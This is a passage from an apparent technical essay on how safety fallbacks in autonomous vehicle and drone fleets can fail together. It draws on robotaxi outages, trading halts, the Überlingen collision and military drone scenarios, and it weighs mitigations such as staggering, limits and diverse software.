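A drone that always breaks right gives an enemy who knows this a 60% chance of a hit. If it breaks right 62% of the time and left 38%, the enemy's chance is about 41% wherever they aim, so the drone is safer if it sometimes uses the worse manoeuvre. But this doesn't guarantee safety, and the enemy's chance rises if they can wait to see which way the drone turns. Friendly aircraft can't predict a random turn either, so they would need to receive the choice over a secure link. The drone must also choose only among manoeuvres that keep it clear of terrain. Randomising doesn't stop an enemy from provoking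 the fallback to interrupt the mission, because every manoeuvre interrupts it.

Mission rules can address provocation more directly. A commander might decide before takeoff that a drone will fly home if it loses its link over friendly territory, but continue along an approved route without using its weapons if it loses the link over enemy territory. Brief jamming then achieves much less. However, the drone spends longer in danger while nobody can recall it, and engineers have to verify its behaviour under every rule. The choice of rule also depends on the drone's estimate of its position, so an enemy who falsifies that estimate can control which rule applies.

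A simpler rule is to wait a minute before treating the link as lost. The enemy then has to keep jamming for the whole minute, which makes the jammer easier to find. But at 200 m/s, the drone flies 12 kilometres in that time with no one in control of it.

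## Planning for many vehicles falling back at once

Runtime assurance depends on a fallback that is available and leads somewhere safe. A fallback that meets these conditions for one drone may not meet them for many drones at once. For example, if forty drones are each programmed to fly home when they lose their radio link, and all lose it at the same moment, they may reach one runway within minutes of each other, some of them low on fuel.

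Fallbacks coincide because vehicles in a fleet run the same software, depend on the same satellites and radio network, and drive through the same storms. A software fault triggered at midnight, for example, appears in all of them at once.

### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose a fleet has 100 vehicles and each one falls back in 1% of hours. If the causes are independent, the chance that exactly k vehicles fall back in the same hour is

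C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k vehicles from 100. On average one vehicle falls back each hour. More than five do so in about one hour in 1,900. The chance of 20 or more is about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, so the operator could wait far longer than the age of the universe without seeing it.

Now suppose that each vehicle still falls back in 1% of hours, but a tenth of those fallbacks have causes that affect every vehicle at once. The whole fleet then stops in 0.1% of hours, which is about once every six weeks if it operates round the clock.

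Tests of a single vehicle would not reveal the difference, because its record is the same in both cases. The fleet still averages one fallback an hour, too. A recovery crew that can handle five vehicles an hour would cope for weeks and then face 100 at once. To reduce fleet-wide stops to about one a year, engineers would have to cut the shared fraction from 10% to about 1%.

The figures are illustrative and cover only accidental causes. An enemy can also create a shared cause deliberately by jamming a whole area.

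### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

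These cars may not use runtime assurance in the strict sense, but stopping to request help serves as a fallback, and a reasonable one when a single car meets a broken traffic light. Suppose that ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If the fleet sends five requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If it sends 15, the queue grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes for an answer.

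Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo operated only hundreds in the city, so this is probably the number of stoppages. SFCTA also counts at least 63 occasions when somebody had to retrieve a car by hand, and reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had for each car.

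The same shortage of people affected emergency services. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one wait lasted 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The outage also hit mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so it could have cut the cars off from help when they needed it.

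A car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help may still be unsafe. When a driverless car cannot continue, it should reach a state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the industry's definition of this state to include a minimum standard.

Waymo can now message the whole fleet during a regional outage, so that cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting confirmation. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also gives every car another shared input, so a mistaken or forged message could affect them all.

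Gioino (2026) reports that over a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated roads. Police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors could open, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

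According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were, and several vehicles behind ran into them. This explanation is unofficial, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* appeared in April. If the column is right, the fallback worked as designed in every car, but the design was unsafe for a fleet. The Next Web (2026) compares the incident with a human driver falling ill at the wheel, which creates one hazard instead of a hundred.

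China suspended new licences after the incident and resumed authorisations in July, according to San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*. A draft national standard described in the 凤凰网 column would require cars to handle an unreliable link using only their on-board systems.

Waymo's cars have since stopped for other causes that affected many at once. Some ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). On 18 November, heavy rain left cars stuck on flooded streets, and the company paused its San Francisco service. One car idled in the road with its rider told to stay inside (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, Waymo withdrew the fleet before the next storm arrived (Los Angeles Times,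 *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). It could do so because the storm was forecast, but an attack would probably come without warning.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges also use automatic fallbacks. If a price moves too far too quickly, the exchange halts trading to give people time to reconsider. But traders use the price of one security to value others, so halting one can cause problems for trading in others.

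US markets had 1,278 trading halts on the morning of 24 August 2015. Of these, 1,058 were in only 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds that hold a basket of other securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That is an average of more than three halts per product, so many products must have resumed trading and halted again, much like a vehicle switching repeatedly between two controllers. Safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange had delayed the opening of nearly half the securities the funds held. Traders then struggled to judge what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell rapidly.

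The delayed openings cannot explain all of the volatility and halts. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. In addition, 80% of exchange-traded products never halted. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' halts to a surge in trading while fewer people were offering to buy and sell. How closely a fund followed the S&P 500 index strongly predicted whether it halted. The falling market was therefore a shared cause of the halts, in addition to any spread from one security to another.

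China introduced a rule for halting its whole stock market in January 2016. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute. On 4 January the first halt began at 1:12 p.m., and the market closed for the day at 1:33, six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the market closed about half an hour after it opened. Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* gives these times and reports that the regulator suspended the rule from 8 January.

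The regulator said the halts were not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. Fortune (2016) reports that analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell quickly. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect", in which prices become more volatile near the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's data support the model, although whether the effect occurred in China is disputed.

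Markets resemble fleets in that many participants respond to the same event, and each response changes the conditions for the others. But a robotaxi does not speed up because it expects other robotaxis to stop. A stalled car also blocks only the roads around it, whereas a price affects traders everywhere within moments. And a market can close for the day, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. The trading halts are good evidence that sensible safeguards can interact badly, but not of how often this will happen with vehicles. An enemy may be the closest parallel to a trader, because an enemy can also learn where the limit is and act before it is reached.

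### When safety systems give conflicting instructions

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that coordinates how they avoid collisions. If two aircraft are about to collide, one system tells its crew to climb and sends that choice to the other aircraft, whose system then tells its crew to descend. If both systems pick the same direction at once, the aircraft's identification numbers determine which system changes its choice.

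| | Second aircraft climbs | Second aircraft descends |
|---|---|---|
| **First aircraft climbs** | Risk of collision | Safe |
| **First aircraft descends** | Safe | Risk of collision |

Either safe combination works if both crews follow the same one. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, the 757's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft.

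At Überlingen, the air traffic controller did not know what TCAS had advised. German investigators found that the international rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots now have clear instructions to follow TCAS. ASTM F3269 requires the switch inside one vehicle to pass on commands from exactly one source, but nothing enforced such a rule across the two aircraft at Überlingen. Adding an independent safety system can therefore make a collision more likely if nobody has decided which system has priority.

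Safety systems can also leave vehicles stuck. Suppose two vehicles meet on a single-lane bridge, each with a control barrier function filter that keeps them at least 2 metres apart. Let h be the gap minus 2 metres. If the filters share the permitted closing speed equally, each vehicle may approach at up to αh/2. With α = 0.5 and h = 10, that is 2.5 m/s. If both go as fast as their filters allow, h after *t* seconds is

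h = 10e^(−0.5t)

After ten seconds, h is about 7 centimetres and each vehicle is moving at less than 2 centimetres a second. The vehicles never collide, but neither gets across. The filters would permit reversing, but they never command it while both advanced controllers command forward motion.

This is a **deadlock**. The thirteen simulated robots with a Simplex monitor had a similar problem, retreating so much that none reached its target. A priority rule can resolve a deadlock, for example by making the vehicle with the lower identification number reverse. As with TCAS, both vehicles have to know the rule and follow it.

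### When the other fleet belongs to an opponent

Opposing forces share no such rule and have good reason to hide how their fallbacks work. There appears to be no documented case of two military fallbacks provoking each other, so the danger is inferred from how these systems behave, with some indirect support from trading halts.

A drone might fly at 60 metres to avoid radar and climb to 600 metres when it loses its link. If a network fault makes forty such drones climb together, an opponent's radar shows forty aircraft that it did not show a minute earlier. The opponent cannot see the network fault and may reasonably take the climb for the start of an attack. If the drones instead turn for home together, the opponent may see a retreat and advance, or suspect that the other side is clearing the area before a missile strike.

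Each side's monitors might also respond to the other side's fallbacks. Suppose both sides' drones turn away and accelerate whenever a hostile aircraft manoeuvres suddenly nearby. If a false alarm makes one drone turn, nearby drones on the other side react, and their manoeuvres trigger more drones on the first side. The monitors on both sides might then not return control while the other side's aircraft are still manoeuvring.

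A natural event, such as a solar storm that disrupts satellite navigation, could make vehicles on both sides fall back at once. Each side would lose its own position data and then see the other side's aircraft behave strangely. Jamming before an attack could look the same. Human commanders might recognise that the storm had affected both sides, but only if the fallbacks leave them time.

### Staggering, limits and signals

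Vehicles can take turns to fall back if the danger is not immediate. If 100 drones lose their link and each waits a random time of up to ten minutes before going home, about ten set off each minute. Waymo did something similar during the power cut by telling its cars to park and returning them to depots in waves. Staggering suits lost links and low batteries better than collisions, because a drone about to hit a hill cannot wait. The longest wait counts towards the system's total delay.

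An operator can also limit how many vehicles enter an area, so that all of them have room to stop. The limit should account for everything the fallback needs, such as parking spaces, runway time and remote workers. A fleet-level monitor could stop sending vehicles into an area once, say, five had fallen back there within ten minutes. But if that monitor is one central computer, losing contact with it must not itself make every vehicle stop.

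Adversaries could agree on a signal that means "this aircraft is falling back and not attacking". A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent. It required ships manoeuvring in sight of each other to signal their intentions, and it forbade simulated attacks. The agreement relied on human crews, so it is only weak evidence that automatic signals would work. An attacker could send the signal falsely. The signal would be more credible if it committed the aircraft to something the other side could check, such as turning away within 30 seconds. Even an honest signal would help an enemy who is trying to provoke the fallback, by confirming that the attempt has succeeded.

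### Diverse fallbacks and shared architecture

Using different software in different vehicles reduces the chance that one fault stops them all, the same defence that *GURU* describes in the nuclear industry. Suppose the fleet of 100 is divided between two programs, each of which has a fault that stops all its vehicles once in 1,000 hours:

| Fleet | At least 50 vehicles stop together | All 100 stop together |
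|---|---|---|
| One program | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 1,000 hours |
| Two independent programs, 50 vehicles each | About once in 500 hours | Once in a million hours |

Partial stops become twice as common, but a complete stop becomes a thousand times rarer. The thousandfold figure is optimistic, because Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Different software also gives little protection against jamming if both programs need the same satellite signal. Vehicles must still share the same rules for avoiding one another, since two aircraft with different rules may both descend.

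The U.S. Air Force faces this choice with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In February 2026 it was testing a government-owned software framework, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), on General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. A-GRA is meant to let the Air Force install any supplier's software on any compliant aircraft, so that no single company controls the upgrades. *Air Force Integrates A-GRA Across Multiple CCA Platforms* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Collins Aerospace and Shield AI were supplying the mission software. FlightGlobal's *USAF demonstrates interoperable autonomy architecture across competing CCAs* describes the demonstration on both aircraft as successful.

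Aircraft that share the A-GRA architecture can run different software. A-GRA could increase software diversity, because the Air Force could fly two suppliers' software on identical aircraft, or replace one supplier's software if it proved faulty. A fault in one maker's autopilot, like the one behind the YFQ-42A crash in April, would not necessarily affect the other maker's aircraft.

But a mistake in the common specification could appear in every supplier's software, and an enemy who learned to exploit it could use the same attack on every type of aircraft. The Air Force also wants to deploy "the best algorithms" quickly across compliant aircraft. If one supplier's algorithm goes into all of them, they could all fail in the same way even though their airframes differ. The Air Force could prevent this by giving each formation at least two fallbacks that use different software and sensors,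 and by testing what the whole formation does when a shared component fails.
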